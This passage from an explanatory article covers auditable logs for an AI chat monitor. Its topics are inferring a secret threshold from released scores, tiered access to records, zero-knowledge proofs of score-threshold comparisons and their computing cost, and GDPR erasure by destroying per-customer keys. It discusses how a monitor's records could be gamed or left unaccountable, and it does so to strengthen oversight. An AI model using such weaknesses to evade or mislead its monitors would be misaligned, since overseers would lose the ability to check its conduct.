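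Hiding only the threshold does little if a reader receives many records with their scores. If the highest score that led to a decision to continue is 0.79 and the lowest that led to a stop is 0.80, the reader can tell that the threshold is about 0.80. A company that wants to keep the threshold secret has to limit access to the scores too.

### Separate levels of access

A company can also give different people access to different parts of the record. For the chat monitor, it might choose this arrangement:

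| Part of the record | Customer | Outside auditor | Monitor's engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome and time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score and threshold | On a complaint | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt and rules | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conversation | Their own | For a sample | With approval |

Solozobov describes an early example, a secure log from 1999 in which each entry has its own encryption key and a list of who may read it. An intruder can't change entries written before the break-in without being detected, but can still delete them or add false ones.

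Strict access rules can burden the people who need the records. OpenAI let the publishers inspect its training data only in a controlled environment, on laptops in a single room in San Francisco. The publishers complain of cross-country trips and nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and say that OpenAI's engineers later erased their programs and search results from one machine. Access levels also protect only the copies they cover, so restricting an archive is little use if an engineer sends the same entries to an open database.

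### Proving the comparison without the numbers

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The company could prove that the score was below the threshold while keeping both numbers secret. It would first publish a commitment to each number. A commitment is like a digest with a random value mixed in, but it also allows arithmetic on the hidden numbers. The company would then prove that the threshold minus the score is at least 0.01.

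Such proofs take fairly little computing time and storage. With Bulletproofs, a method from 2018, a proof that a hidden number lies within a 64-bit range is 672 bytes long. A computer can produce one in a few hundredths of a second. At 0.02 seconds each, 10 million proofs a day would use two or three processor cores and take up 6.7 gigabytes.

The company has to commit to the threshold before the decision, or it could pick a convenient one afterwards. Even then, the proof can't show that the threshold was sensible. If the hidden threshold were 1.00, the monitor would let almost everything continue and every proof would still be valid.

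Proving that the monitor really gave the conversation 0.78 is much harder, because the proof has to cover the model's calculations. The 2024 zkLLM paper reported that its system could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Newer systems may well be faster, but at 15 minutes each, proving 10 million verdicts a day would occupy about 104,000 such systems around the clock. Proving a single disputed verdict would be more realistic, provided the company still had the conversation and the model.

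### Erasing data from an unalterable log

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, for example when a company no longer needs it. A hash chain makes erasure difficult, because deleting a conversation from the row for 3 March would look like tampering. Solozobov cites a proposal to record decisions by connected devices on a blockchain, a shared log that nobody can rewrite. Because of the conflict with the GDPR, the design had to keep some of the data outside the chain.

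The chat monitor's log could work the same way. The row would hold only a protected digest of the conversation, while the text would be stored separately and encrypted with a different key for each customer, as Solozobov suggests. Destroying the key and the random value would also make the copies in old backups unreadable, so nobody would have to search for them.

At 32 bytes each, the keys for 100 million customers would take up only 3.2 gigabytes. Guarding them is harder than storing them, because the company has to destroy every copy of a key on request and must never lose one by accident. Destroying a key also does not affect text that somebody has already decrypted, such as a conversation handed over to a court. And the encrypted text still exists, so a regulator might not accept that the company has erased it.

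The row would still contain the time, the score and the conversation number. These remain personal data as long as the company can connect them to the customer, so it would also have to delete that connection or have a legal reason to keep it.

The GDPR lets a company refuse to erase data that EU or national law requires it to keep, which could include the AI Act's six months of logs for high-risk systems. The company may also keep data it needs for a legal claim. An American court order isn't a duty under EU or national law, which put OpenAI in an awkward position in the summer of 2025. To refuse a European user's erasure request, it would probably have had to rely on the exception for legal claims. Releasing the European logs in September removed most of the problem.

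Erasure can also work against the person who asks for it. Suppose the customer in the chatbot example lives in the EU and has the conversation erased in May 2025, ten months before complaining. The company could still check the score against the threshold, but nobody could read the conversation to judge whether the company should have stepped in.
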